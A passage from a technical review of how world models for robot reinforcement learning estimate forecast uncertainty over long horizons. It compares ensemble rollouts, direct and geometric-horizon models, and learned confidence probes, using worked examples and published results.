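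| Steps ahead | Spread when keeping one member (correct) | Spread when redrawing | One-sigma coverage when redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 m | 1.04 m | 68% |
| 5 | 2.69 m | 2.33 m | 61% |
| 10 | 4.36 m | 3.30 m | 55% |
| 30 | 10.5 m | 5.7 m | 41% |
| 100 | 31.6 m | 10.4 m | 26% |

The coverage figures are averages over many balloons, each with its own wind. Both schemes use the same perfectly calibrated one-step model, so no test of one-step forecasts could distinguish them.

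Redrawing, the wrong scheme, would even pass the composition test of horizon consistency, while keeping a member, the correct one, would fail it. With redrawing, the variance is 2.18 at two steps and 4.36 at four, exactly what chaining two two-step forecasts gives. With a kept member, the variance is 2.36 at two steps and 5.44 at four, but chaining gives only 4.72. The correct forecast fails for the same reason as the rolling ball's did. Position alone is not a complete state, because it leaves out what the flight so far has revealed about the wind.

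Redrawing the member at each step would be right if the model's errors at successive steps were unrelated, which may be roughly true when a rollout passes through very different situations, each with its own gap in the data. But an error in the model's estimate of a robot's weight or friction pushes every prediction the same way. Keeping one member for the whole rollout can represent both cases, because each member is a complete hypothesis about the dynamics, with its own errors in every situation. It also lets us separate the two kinds of uncertainty at long range. In the balloon example, each member's futures have a variance of 100 around their average, and these averages have a variance of 900.

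Keeping the same ensemble member throughout a rollout doesn't guarantee a correct uncertainty estimate, because a handful of networks gives only a rough estimate of spread. Even if five members were independent draws from the right normal distribution, the standard deviation computed from them would be less than half the true value about 9% of the time. No sampling scheme can reveal an error that all the members share.

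For control, Chua and colleagues found that the choice of propagation method mattered much less than the choice of model. PETS replans after every action, so an error in a distant forecast may matter little. The finding is somewhat reassuring for such planners, but we can't infer from it whether a probability stated for step 100 is right.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) describes redrawing as the mechanism behind most of the recent methods that learn behaviour from a world model.

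### Keeping rollouts short

One of these methods avoids most of the problem by keeping its simulations short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses a world model to produce training data. MBPO starts from a situation the robot actually encountered, simulates k steps, and gives the results to an ordinary learning algorithm, which uses them to improve a policy (a rule for choosing actions). It thus replaces a few long rollouts from the start of the task with many short ones from real situations.

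Their analysis limits how far a policy's real return, its total reward with later rewards counting less, can fall below the return estimated with these branches. After some algebra, the possible shortfall is proportional to

γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m.

γ is the factor by which a reward's value shrinks with each step of delay, ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's one-step error under the new policy. Longer branches reduce the first term and increase the second, so an extra step helps as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m. If γ is 0.99, ε_π is 0.10 and ε_m is 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m is 0.10 or more, the best length under this bound is zero, which means not using the model at all.

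In the experiments, the rollout length k followed a fixed schedule and did not depend on the ensemble's uncertainty. For the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, k rose from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping it at 1 retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them produced worse policies than training on shorter ones.

In a task with a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps of experience as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million. Janner and colleagues also compared returns in the model with returns in the real simulator. The two were highly correlated for the Hopper, and the model's returns were generally too low. This comparison is a useful check on whether the policy exploits the model's errors, but it covers only average reward, not the spread of the forecasts.

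MBPO-style training is still standard teaching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training often uses 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one once the model is good enough, but that real data is still essential to limit the model's bias.

### Penalising uncertainty

Short rollouts give less protection when the robot has only a fixed set of recordings, because no new experience will correct the model where it is wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, deal with this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

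r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u estimates the model's error there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is at least as large as the true one-step error for every state and action, the policy's penalised return in the model never exceeds its real return.

This result is probably the best theoretical support for the first view. The gap between predicted and real return is a sum of one term per simulated step, and each term depends only on the model's error at that step. A planner can therefore get a safe estimate of long-run reward without a calibrated distribution for step 100. The estimate stays safe whether or not errors cancel, because the penalty includes each error at full size.

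The guarantee requires a large penalty, though. Under the mildest assumptions in the paper, λ equals γ r_max / (1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ at 0.99 and r_max at 1, λ is 99. An error bound of just 0.01 then subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, almost as much as the largest possible reward.

The guarantee also depends on a valid u, which nobody has in practice. Yu and colleagues used the model's predicted variance instead. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original experiments tried only a "max aleatory" penalty, based on the largest noise estimate among the ensemble members. Because this penalty measures noise rather than error, a gusty place that the model has learned perfectly gets a large penalty, while a place where every member confidently predicts the wrong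 outcome gets almost none. Chua and colleagues had already found that these variances can take any value outside the training data, which is where the penalty matters most.

Later researchers tried penalties that use the members' disagreement. RWM-U, from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), does this for a four-legged robot, using the same disagreement signal that Singh found to be far too small. MOPO substantially outperformed MBPO and earlier methods on standard tests of learning from recordings. Those tests measured returns, so they show the penalty was useful but not that u was a valid bound.

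### Seeking uncertainty out

A robot that can still collect data should instead visit places where its model is uncertain. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) describes Plan2Explore, in which five small networks each predict a numerical summary of the next camera image. The variance of their predictions is the exploration reward. The agent learns in imagined rollouts to reach situations where the networks disagree strongly, then goes there and retrains the model on what it sees.

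Disagreement works better here than prediction error. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep watching a television showing random static, because the errors would always be large. But the five networks all learn to predict the average image, so their disagreement fades even though the static remains unpredictable.

Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks with only camera images as input. The agent first explored without a task, then received a reward function for standing, walking or running. Policies trained in its world model performed almost as well as those of an agent that had received the task reward from the start.

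Exploration only needs disagreement to rank places correctly, so success on these tasks is no evidence that the disagreement has the right scale. The reward also sums one-step disagreements along the imagined path, which doesn't measure how uncertain the forecast for a distant step is.

### Stopping a rollout when uncertainty gets too high

A fixed rollout length is too short in familiar situations and too long in unfamiliar ones, so several methods use uncertainty to determine where to stop. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of MBPO's rollouts this way, up to a maximum of 10 steps. Its successor, Infoprop, by Frauenknecht and colleagues, also accounts for error that builds up gradually over the rollout.

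At each step, Infoprop combines the members' forecasts into one estimate of the environment's own behaviour, leaving out their disagreement. It then draws a prediction from a random member and uses that draw to estimate the real system's state. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) compares this to recovering a signal from a noisy channel, with the environment's randomness as the signal and the model's epistemic uncertainty as the noise. The more the members disagree, the less certain the estimate of the real state is. Infoprop measures this uncertainty as lost information and adds it up along the rollout.

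The model's information losses on real recorded steps set two limits on a rollout. The rollout ends if a single step loses more information than 99% of the recorded steps, or if its total loss exceeds 100 times the 1st-percentile loss on those steps.

Frauenknecht and colleagues say that redrawing members makes forecasts too wide. This is compatible with the balloon example, where redrawing makes the forecast too narrow, because the two claims use different standards. Redrawing gives a spread of 10.4 metres after 100 steps. That is slightly too wide if the wind is known, since the spread should then be 10 metres, but much too narrow for someone who doesn't know the wind and needs a spread of 31.6 metres. Infoprop aims for the equivalent of the 10-metre spread because it produces training data that should resemble real experience. A safety engineer who wants to know where this balloon might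 end up needs the 31.6-metre spread.

Leaving out the ensemble's disagreement also requires its average prediction to be nearly unbiased. If the wind is 0.3 metres per step but the ensemble's average estimate is zero, a 100-step forecast with a 10-metre spread would be centred 30 metres from the truth. Infoprop's stopping limits have to end the rollout well before step 100.

On the Hopper, Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 11 for MBPO. Frauenknecht and colleagues compared simulated and real values of one of the robot's measured variables. Infoprop's values matched the real ones closely, while the older methods produced severe outliers. This comparison is closer to a calibration check than a reward score is, although it tests whole collections of states rather than individual forecasts. On several tasks, the policies did at least as well as the predecessor's. On a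 simulated humanoid, learning became unstable, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute mainly to how the learning algorithm used the data.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use disagreement between small predictors to guide exploration and to discard unreliable imagined rollouts. This disagreement is their proxy for the "knowledge boundary", the region where the model predicts reliably. They report better results than earlier methods on benchmarks that include simulated driving, Atari games and a memory test. These results again measure how well the agents perform and don't show whether the boundary lies where the model's errors become large.

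*Intercepting the Future* (Syed, Jakobsson et al., 2026) presents AHEAD, a system that helps a robot arm catch moving objects by predicting where they will be. At each step, AHEAD draws five samples from a single model rather than an ensemble. It stops the rollout when the samples' variance exceeds the 90th percentile of the values seen in training, usually after three to five steps. This variance shows how random the model predicts the future to be, so a wrong prediction with low variance won't stop the rollout.

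AHEAD succeeded on 79% to 97% of attempts across 20 simulated scenarios. Eight of these also tested a much simpler tracker that assumed constant acceleration and looked as far ahead as AHEAD did. The simpler tracker reached 64% to 91%, while AHEAD stayed above 87%, so much of the success seems to come from predicting the motion at all. These figures measure catches, not whether the threshold marks the point where forecasts become unreliable.

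Stopping rollouts early can also save computing time while training the world model itself. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained a model of a four-legged robot on rollouts of up to 32 steps and cut each one short when five prediction heads disagreed too much. The threshold was the typical disagreement at the second step after a warm-up period. Rollouts were short at first and grew longer as the model improved.

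This method reached the accuracy of fixed 32-step training with 924 rollout steps instead of 3,250, or 72% fewer. Training with a fixed length of 8 steps reduced the number nearly as much, so Zymla and colleagues also compared the final errors. Errors are scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Training method | Saving in rollout steps | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
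|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 32 steps | none | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Fixed 8 steps | 66% | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Stopping on disagreement | 72% | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The advantage over short fixed rollouts appears only at long range. To find out where it came from, Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from their runs and trained new models with the same lengths but no uncertainty threshold. The new models were as accurate as the originals, to within random variation. The gain therefore came from lengthening the rollouts gradually, and disagreement provided a good schedule without hand-tuning. They say their threshold is not calibrated for coverage and suggest replacing it with one based on errors measured on held-out rollouts.

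## Second view: predict each horizon directly and train the horizons to agree

On the second view, a model that has to forecast step 100 should learn from what happened at step 100. A rollout reaches step 100 through 100 predictions, each starting from the previous prediction and its errors, even when the recordings show where the robot was 100 steps later. A model that forecasts step 100 directly learns from that recorded outcome and needs only one pass.

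The argument is strongest when a model's input leaves out something that persists. Suppose a company has recorded thousands of the balloon flights described earlier, each with its own steady wind and a random starting place, so that a balloon's position gives no clue to its wind. A one-step model that receives only the position learns a variance of 1.09 per step, which is exactly right for one step but gives a spread of only 10.4 metres when rolled out to step 100. A model trained to predict the position 100 steps later learns the correct spread, 31.6 metres, without receiving the wind as an input, because the recorded positions already include the drift.

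### Forecasting a chosen step

The simplest design gives the network the number of steps as an extra input. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) defines such a model as

m(x | s, a, n) = probability that the state is x after n steps,

given that the robot starts in state s, takes action a and then follows a fixed policy. One network answers for every n, and an evaluator can check its coverage at each n separately.

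*The Right Future for Action* (2026) uses a related design in a robot control system. The system's network has a fixed number of slots for information about the future, divided evenly among several horizons. Each slot is labeled with its horizon, and each horizon has its own outputs and training targets. The slots exchange information, so evidence about one moment can improve the forecast for another. This exchange doesn't force the forecasts to obey the laws of probability, so they could still make it more likely that a tower has fallen by step 20 than by step 30.

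Direct forecasts have less training data at long horizons for the same reason that long horizons are hard to test: a recording contains fewer non-overlapping stretches of that length. A recording of 10,000 steps contains only 100 separate examples of what happens 100 steps later. For errors that follow a bell curve, an estimate of their variance is typically off by 1.4% with 10,000 independent examples and by 14% with 100. For a balloon with gusts but no steady wind, the correct variance is 90 at step 90 and 100 at step 100. If two separate estimates are each off by 14%, the estimate for step 90 can easily be higher than the one for step 100, which contradicts the fact that every gust adds variance. Sharing one network between horizons reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

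A rollout can simulate any sequence of actions, but a direct forecast for step 100 has to either take all 100 actions as input or assume a policy, meaning a rule for choosing them. Even with only two options per step, there are about 10^30 sequences, so recordings can cover almost none of them. Most direct models therefore assume a policy, and their forecasts hold only if the robot follows it. If the recordings come from a different policy, they contain no examples of where the assumed policy would have led by step 100.

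### Jumping to a random moment

One family of models gets around the missing recordings by forecasting a random moment instead of a chosen one. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, trace it to the γ-models that Michael Janner, the lead author of the MBPO paper, and others introduced in 2020. Imagine that the robot follows its policy and, after every step, stops with probability 1 − γ. The model learns the distribution of the state in which it stops:

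m_γ = (1 − γ) × (p₁ + γ p₂ + γ² p₃ + …),

where p_k is the distribution of the state k steps ahead. The stopping time has a geometric distribution, so researchers call this a geometric horizon model. A "jumpy" world model is a broader name for one that skips the steps between.

The average jump is 1/(1 − γ) steps long, or 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Individual jumps vary a lot. When γ is 0.99, about one in ten ends within 10 steps and one in twenty lasts longer than 298.

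This forecast is useful because planners usually discount later rewards by the same factor γ. A policy's expected total discounted reward is then the average reward at the end of a jump, divided by 1 − γ. For example, if a robot earns one point for every step at its goal, γ is 0.99, and 30% of jumps end at the goal, the policy is worth 0.3 / 0.01 = 30 points. The planner can estimate this from a batch of single jumps instead of rollouts hundreds of steps long.

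The spread of a geometric forecast includes randomness in the stopping time, so it is not an error bar for any particular step. If a box on a conveyor belt moves exactly one metre per step, its position at every step is certain. Yet a perfect model with a γ of 0.9 gives a distribution with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 9.5 metres, all of it due to the random stopping time.

A model that covers every value of γ contains the step-by-step distributions in principle, as the coefficients of the series above. But recovering step 100 would require differentiating the model's output 99 times with respect to γ, and even a tiny error would make the result useless. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* describes the same problem more simply, noting that a sampled state doesn't show how far ahead it lies. It adds that a geometric model has to learn the long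 tail of distant moments, which is hard. The paper's own algorithm caps very large horizons.

Farebrother and colleagues also note that these models preserve average rewards but not the statistics of whole paths. Suppose 10% of a drone's jumps end in a no-fly zone. This could mean that every flight spends about a tenth of its time there, or that one flight in ten spends all its time there. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the chance of ever entering the zone is 100% in the first and 10% in the second.

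### How the errors return during training

A geometric model can learn from single recorded steps, because the robot either stops after the next step or carries on from there:

m_γ from here = (1 − γ) × (the next state) + γ × (m_γ from the next state).

Each training target comes from one recorded transition. It gives weight 1 − γ to the recorded next state and weight γ to the model's own forecast from that state, with the next action chosen by the policy under study. The model can therefore learn about a policy that produced none of the recordings. Learning from one's own predictions is called bootstrapping, and with a γ of 0.99 it supplies 99% of the target.

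According to Jesse Farebrother and colleagues, earlier versions developed a systematic bias at long horizons because of bootstrapping, which means training a model partly on its own predictions. In 2025 they proposed temporal difference flows to control the bias. A flow model generates a state by starting from random noise and moving it gradually, with a network that gives the velocity at each point. For the recorded part of the target, the network learns to match the velocity along the straight line from the noise to the real next state, at a random point on that line. For the bootstrapped part, it learns to match the velocity given by a slowly updated copy of itself that forecasts from the next state. The long forecast thus learns from the copy's whole route from noise to a state, not only from its finished samples.

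Better generators reduce the error in each update, but errors can still add up. Suppose a model's error is the most it can misstate the probability of any event, and training matches every target to within ε. The long-range forecast can then be wrong by as much as ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. A rollout from a one-step model with error ε, stopped at the same random time, has the same worst case. The difference is that the geometric model accumulates error during training, while the one-step model accumulates it during use. Although the worst case is the same, the geometric model may well do better in practice, because the planner doesn't have to feed odd generated intermediate states back into it.

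A direct model that bootstraps from single steps assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future. If it receives only the balloon's position, it learns the same forecast that a chain of one-step predictions would give. With a γ of 0.99, that forecast has a spread of 10.4 metres at the end of a jump. The correct spread is 43.5 metres, because some jumps last long enough for the wind to carry the balloon very far. The best argument for direct forecasting is that distant outcomes already include the persistent effects nobody noticed. That argument applies to models that learn from recorded distant outcomes, but not to models that skip steps only when somebody uses them. Farebrother and colleagues assume a complete state throughout, which is much safer in a simulator than with a camera.

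### Building long jumps from short ones

A single network can take γ as an input and cover many horizons, but Farebrother and colleagues describe this as challenging. Variance rises with the horizon, which makes long forecasts less accurate and training less stable. To address this, they construct the long-horizon distribution partly from the short-horizon one, which is easier to learn.

Take short jumps with a γ of 0.9 and long jumps with a γ of 0.99. To produce a long jump, draw a short one. Stop there with probability 0.1, and otherwise continue from that point with a long jump:

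m_0.99 = 0.1 × m_0.9 + 0.9 × (m_0.9 followed by m_0.99).

The rule works because a short jump ends with probability 0.1 at each step, and only a tenth of these endings are final. The overall chance of stopping is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per step, which is the correct rate for a long jump. The average lengths also agree, since 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.

The hovering drone also passes. If it starts 3 metres from the mark, the correct short jump ends at 1.42 metres on average and the correct long jump at 0.25 metres. A long jump that starts where a short one ended finishes at 0.117 metres on average. Combining them gives 0.1 × 1.42 + 0.9 × 0.117, which rounds to 0.25.

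The training rule in the paper differs slightly, because it takes one recorded step before the first jump. For a short factor β and a long factor γ, its three parts have these weights:

- stop at the recorded next state: 1 − γ
- make a short jump from there and stop: γ(1 − γ)/(1 − β)
- make a short jump and then a long one: γ(γ − β)/(1 − β)

With 0.9 and 0.99, the weights are 0.01, 0.099 and 0.891. They add up to one, and the average length is 0.01 × 1 + 0.099 × 11 + 0.891 × 111, which is again 100 steps. The recorded step is essential because a model in which nothing ever moves would satisfy the rule for combining jumps perfectly, and only real transitions can rule it out.

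The loss has one term for each part, and each term trains the long forecast to match the corresponding target. When β equals γ, the last weight is zero and the loss reduces to that of temporal difference flows. Training draws γ at random from a range and then β from the values below it, so the network trains on many pairs of horizons. The network also receives −log(1 − γ) as an input, which made it more sensitive to the discount, probably because raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 barely changes γ itself but doubles the average horizon.

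Using the short forecast cuts the part of the target that depends on the long forecast itself from 99% to 89.1%. In exchange, the long forecast inherits the short one's errors. If training used only this rule, the worst case from above would become

long-range error ≤ (ε + 0.99 × short-range error) / 0.109.

If the short forecast's error reaches its worst case of 10ε, the limit on the long forecast's error is still 100ε. If the short forecast is off by only 2ε, that limit drops to about 27ε. So the rule helps more when the short forecasts are more accurate.

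Farebrother and colleagues warn about this dependence. The last term starts its long jump from a state that the model generated, so errors in the current predictions "can compound and introduce bias". They therefore apply the consistency rule to only 25% of each training batch in their maze tasks and 12.5% in their robot-arm tasks, and use the ordinary loss for the rest. This training pushes the forecasts towards agreement but does not guarantee it.

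Agreement between horizons matters because a planner can describe the same behaviour in more than one way. In the simplest plan here, the robot follows one policy for a short jump and another for a long one, and the planner weights the rewards at the two endpoints by 0.1 and 0.9. If both policies are the same, the robot behaves exactly as it would in a plan with a single long jump. Suppose the model predicts that a single long jump ends at the goal 60% of the time, which makes that plan worth 60 points. If it also predicts that the short jumps end there 20% of the time and the long jumps that follow them 80% of the time, the two-part plan is worth 74. A planner comparing these estimates would prefer the two-part plan, so inconsistent horizons add another kind of error that a search can exploit.

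### Long forecasts improved more than plans did

To test whether the consistency loss makes forecasts more accurate, Farebrother and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used it. In the simulated tasks, a four-legged robot walked through mazes of three sizes, and a robot arm moved one to four cubes. For each of 256 random combinations of starting state and goal, they ran the policy 64 times in the simulator and stopped the runs at random times, after 200 steps on average (γ = 0.995). They compared 2,048 of the resulting states with 2,048 from the model.

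They measured the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. The table gives this distance (lower is better) without and with the consistency loss, for policies from two learning methods.

| Task | Contrastive learning | One-step reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 4.41 → 4.22 | 4.40 → 4.22 |
| Large maze | 5.24 → 4.81 | 5.12 → 4.67 |
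| Giant maze | 6.77 → 5.74 | 7.29 → 5.25 |
| One cube | 1.60 → 1.57 | 1.43 → 1.33 |
| Two cubes | 2.36 → 2.23 | 1.86 → 1.71 |
| Three cubes | 2.15 → 2.10 | 1.80 → 1.71 |
| Four cubes | 2.41 → 2.34 | 2.13 → 2.05 |

The loss helped in all 14 comparisons. Most of the gains were between 2% and 9%. The two large ones, 15% and 28%, were both in the giant maze, where fewer forecasts passed through walls with the loss than without it. A short jump is less likely to cross a wall by mistake, which may be why building on short jumps helps most where walls determine what the robot can reach.

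This is a better test of uncertainty than a reward score. Farebrother and colleagues could rerun the simulator from the same state and compare the whole forecast distribution with the distribution of real outcomes, which is impossible when a recording contains each situation only once. A forecast scores worse if it is too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place. But the distance doesn't distinguish these faults, and even a perfect model would score above zero because the forecasts and outcomes are both random samples. A safety engineer also couldn't work out from the drop in distance from 7.29 to 5.25 how often a 90% region would contain the robot.

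The consistency loss hardly improved planning, raising success rates by a relative 5% on average. Farebrother and colleagues explain that their planner used jumps of 50 to 100 steps on average, while the loss helps most at 200 steps and beyond. They describe the loss as a margin of safety for long forecasts and expect it to matter more in tasks that need longer jumps. That is plausible, but these experiments didn't include such tasks.

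The case for jumpy models as planning tools is much stronger than the case for this particular loss. On the long tasks, planning over sequences of policies succeeded about three times as often, on average, as planning over single actions with a one-step model of the same architecture. With one imitation-learning policy, success at moving three cubes rose from 9% without planning to 92% with it. But the tripling doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated error, because the jumpy planner searched sequences of subgoals while the other searched sequences of single actions. Alrasheed and colleagues found that a planner that scores only a short stretch fails on distant goals even with a perfect simulator.

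### Training the variance to grow

The methods so far learn the width of the forecast from the data alone. *Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) adds a "horizon-calibrated uncertainty" loss, which encourages the predicted variance to grow with the horizon. Its system, HAUWM, trains an ensemble to predict frames at randomly chosen horizons, using large collections of video without recorded actions. The model is then fine-tuned for control.

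The preference has a sensible motive. A video of a robot arm with no record of its commands has many possible continuations, and a model trained to predict a single future must choose one or blur them together. The possibilities multiply over the first few moments because each unknown action adds more. Wan and colleagues want a model whose uncertainty "correctly scales with the temporal horizon", and growth is a reasonable first guess at the correct scaling in this setting.

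Uncertainty does not always grow with the horizon. The variance of the drone's position, for example, hardly changes after step 30. A model that kept widening its forecasts beyond that step would soon become badly underconfident.

In other cases, the correct variance shrinks with the horizon, so the distant future is easier to predict than the near future. Suppose a ball rolls down the side of a bowl and halves its distance from the bottom at every step, and a blurry camera locates it at the start with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres. The correct standard deviation is 4 centimetres after one step, 1 after three and a quarter of a centimetre after five. A forecast whose standard deviation stayed at 4 centimetres would be 16 times too wide by step five.

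Growing uncertainty doesn't make a forecast calibrated, either. When the program redraws the ensemble member at each step, the balloon forecast widens throughout the rollout but still becomes badly overconfident.

When the likelihood loss from the section on ensembles is applied at each horizon separately, it is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error at that horizon, whether that is larger or smaller than at the previous one. The loss therefore needs no extra term to push the variance up or down. Any added reward for variance moves this optimum. For example, if λ log σ² is subtracted from the loss, the best σ² becomes the average squared error divided by 1 − λ. With λ at 0.2, the stated variance is 25% too large and the one-sigma coverage is 74% instead of 68%. If λ rises to 0.5 at long horizons, the stated variance there is twice the correct size and coverage reaches 84%.

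A push like this can still help a model that would otherwise understate its errors, as networks trained on limited data often do, because the two mistakes may roughly cancel. But the right strength for the push then depends on how overconfident the model is at each horizon, which we can only learn from its errors on new data.

Wan and colleagues report that HAUWM, once fine-tuned, significantly outperforms the best earlier methods on simulated control tasks from MetaWorld, the DeepMind Control Suite and RoboDesk. Better control could come from training on many possible futures instead of one, from predicting several horizons, or from the growth term. None of these would require the variance to be the right size. A test of whether the predictions are "calibrated" would compare coverage at each horizon and would have to include scenes in which things settle down.

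## Third view: train the model to report its own confidence

On the third view, a forecasting network already contains information about where its forecast will fail, and training can extract it. When a video model predicts a gripper closing on a pot, its activations for a bare stretch of table differ from those for a half-hidden handle. If some of these differences correlate with larger errors, a small second network, called a probe, can learn to use them to estimate the probability that each part of the prediction is right.

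One reason to prefer a probe to an ensemble is that it requires less training and memory. Large video models have billions of parameters, and an ensemble of five requires about five times the training and memory of a single model, while a probe may add less than half a percent to the model's size.

A better reason is that a probe learns from actual errors. Ensemble members that can express only one bell curve all predict the same wrong height for the Jenga block, but a probe trained on what happened to the block can learn that such forecasts are nearly always wrong. It can also learn from errors at step 100, so nobody has to work out how one-step errors add up.

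### C3: a confidence for each part of a video

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, built a probe called C3 for models that predict a robot's camera video from its first images and planned actions. Their video model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, working on a compressed (latent) version of the video. C3 takes the activations of the model's next-to-last layer, together with the actions, and outputs for each element of the latent video

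q = probability that |predicted value − true value| ≤ ε.

The threshold ε sets how large an error still counts as accurate. Mei and colleagues tried three versions:

- The fixed-threshold version learns a single ε, which somebody chooses before training.
- The multi-class version divides the possible errors into ranges and gives a probability for each range.
- The continuous version takes ε as an input, so a user can choose it afterwards.

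The continuous version gives the most information because its answers at many thresholds form a distribution for the size of the error. The probability should never fall as the threshold rises, but the design doesn't enforce this.

All three versions train with proper scoring rules. The Brier score, for example, gives a penalty of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the error stayed within the threshold and 0 if it didn't. If the prediction is accurate in 70% of similar cases, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%. Mei and colleagues take the training labels from errors at single denoising steps to save computing time. They test calibration on complete generated videos, so the results would also reflect any miscalibration this shortcut causes.

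The first test used 110 recordings from Bridge, a collection of robot-arm videos. Mei and colleagues report the calibration errors for this test only in a bar chart and describe them as low for all three versions. The fixed-threshold version had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), and the continuous version was underconfident at the strictest thresholds. On 83 recordings from DROID, a more varied collection with three camera views, the continuous version had an ECE of 0.073. Its largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence group was 0.174.

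But C3's confidence was only weakly related to the size of the errors. On Bridge, the correlation was −0.37 for the fixed-threshold version and −0.17 for the continuous one, where −1 would be perfect. On DROID it was −0.15. Singh found the opposite fault in the four-legged robot's ensemble, whose disagreement ranked errors well but was far too small. The correlations aren't directly comparable, because C3's are for tiny regions of a frame, where most errors are small. Still, a low ECE is easy to get when most regions are accurate, since a probe could get one by always stating the average accuracy.

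Mei and colleagues also generated several videos from the same inputs and used the variance between them as a low-compute substitute for an ensemble. This variance had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, while C3's confidence had a correlation of −0.36 in the same comparison. (The signs differ because one measures uncertainty and the other confidence.) The probe was therefore slightly worse at ranking errors but needed only one video.

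*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* pools all the frames when it computes calibration, so underconfidence in early frames could cancel overconfidence in later ones, as happened when the drone's horizons were pooled. The results therefore don't show whether C3 is as well calibrated in the last frame as in the first. Heat maps on the paper's project page show uncertainty growing as the generated video departs from the real one. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that uncertainty grows by the right amount.

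One side experiment is a reason for caution about long videos. When Mei and colleagues produced the confidence maps with diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level, the ECE rose to 0.33 and the probe became badly underconfident. They suspect that the recurrence introduced by this technique is the cause. If so, a probe could also lose its calibration in rollouts, which are recurrent by construction. They also warn that C3 may fail to track uncertain regions over time if it has a short memory of past frames.

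### Using the reports to choose new training data

A confidence report can also show where a model needs more training. In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attached a similar probe, with 8.2 million parameters, to a video model with 2.33 billion. They wanted to adapt the video model to 50 new robot tasks without training it on every available recording.

They first trained the probe and a warm-up copy of the video model on 6,248 episodes from the new tasks. They then used the probe to estimate the average risk of error for each task and gave riskier tasks a larger share of 7,298 further episodes, chosen at random within each task. Finally, they retrained the original video model on the selected episodes.

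The probe's risk estimates had rank correlations of 0.54 with the actual error for small regions, 0.59 for frames and 0.60 for tasks. But the 5% of regions with the highest predicted risk overlapped little with the 5% with the largest errors. Liu and colleagues describe the estimates as a ranking signal, which is enough for allocating a budget.

Their method came first on seven of nine measures of video quality and motion among methods that only selected episodes. I doubt better error detection explains this, because selecting the episodes with the largest actual errors, which the probe can only estimate, did worse on eight of the nine. Choosing the worst episodes overall can concentrate training on a few hard tasks, whereas setting a quota for each task and sampling at random keeps more variety. Oddly, the random baseline, a model retrained on 7,298 random episodes, did worse on six measures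 than the warm-up model, which had trained on fewer. Something besides the choice of episodes therefore seems to affect the scores.

A method that collects data where predicted error is highest keeps using its data budget on tasks whose outcomes depend on friction that no camera can show, much like the agent that would keep watching television static. To choose tasks well, a data collector needs to know how much of the predicted error comes from what the model hasn't learned.

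### Learning from pairs of outcomes

Suppose one coin is fair and another has a fixed bias, landing heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both equally likely given the model's information. The correct forecast for the next toss is 50% heads for either coin, so training on single tosses does not reward a model for distinguishing them.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson et al., 2024) trains a model on two independent outcomes of the same situation. The model predicts the first outcome, then predicts the second after seeing the first, which the paper calls "cheating". Seeing the first toss doesn't improve the forecast for the fair coin. For the other coin, a first toss of heads raises the probability of the heads-heavy version to 90%, so the correct forecast for a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

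| | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the first toss | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of heads on the second, after a head | 50% | 82% |
| Chance of two heads | 25% | 41% |
| Variance of the true chance of heads | 0 | 0.16 |

The last row follows from the others:

variance of the true chance = P(two heads) − P(heads)².

For the coin of unknown bias, this is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.4. That is exactly right, because the coin's true chance of heads is either 10% or 90%, and both are 40 percentage points from 50%. The total variance of a single toss is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from not knowing the coin's bias and 0.09 from chance.

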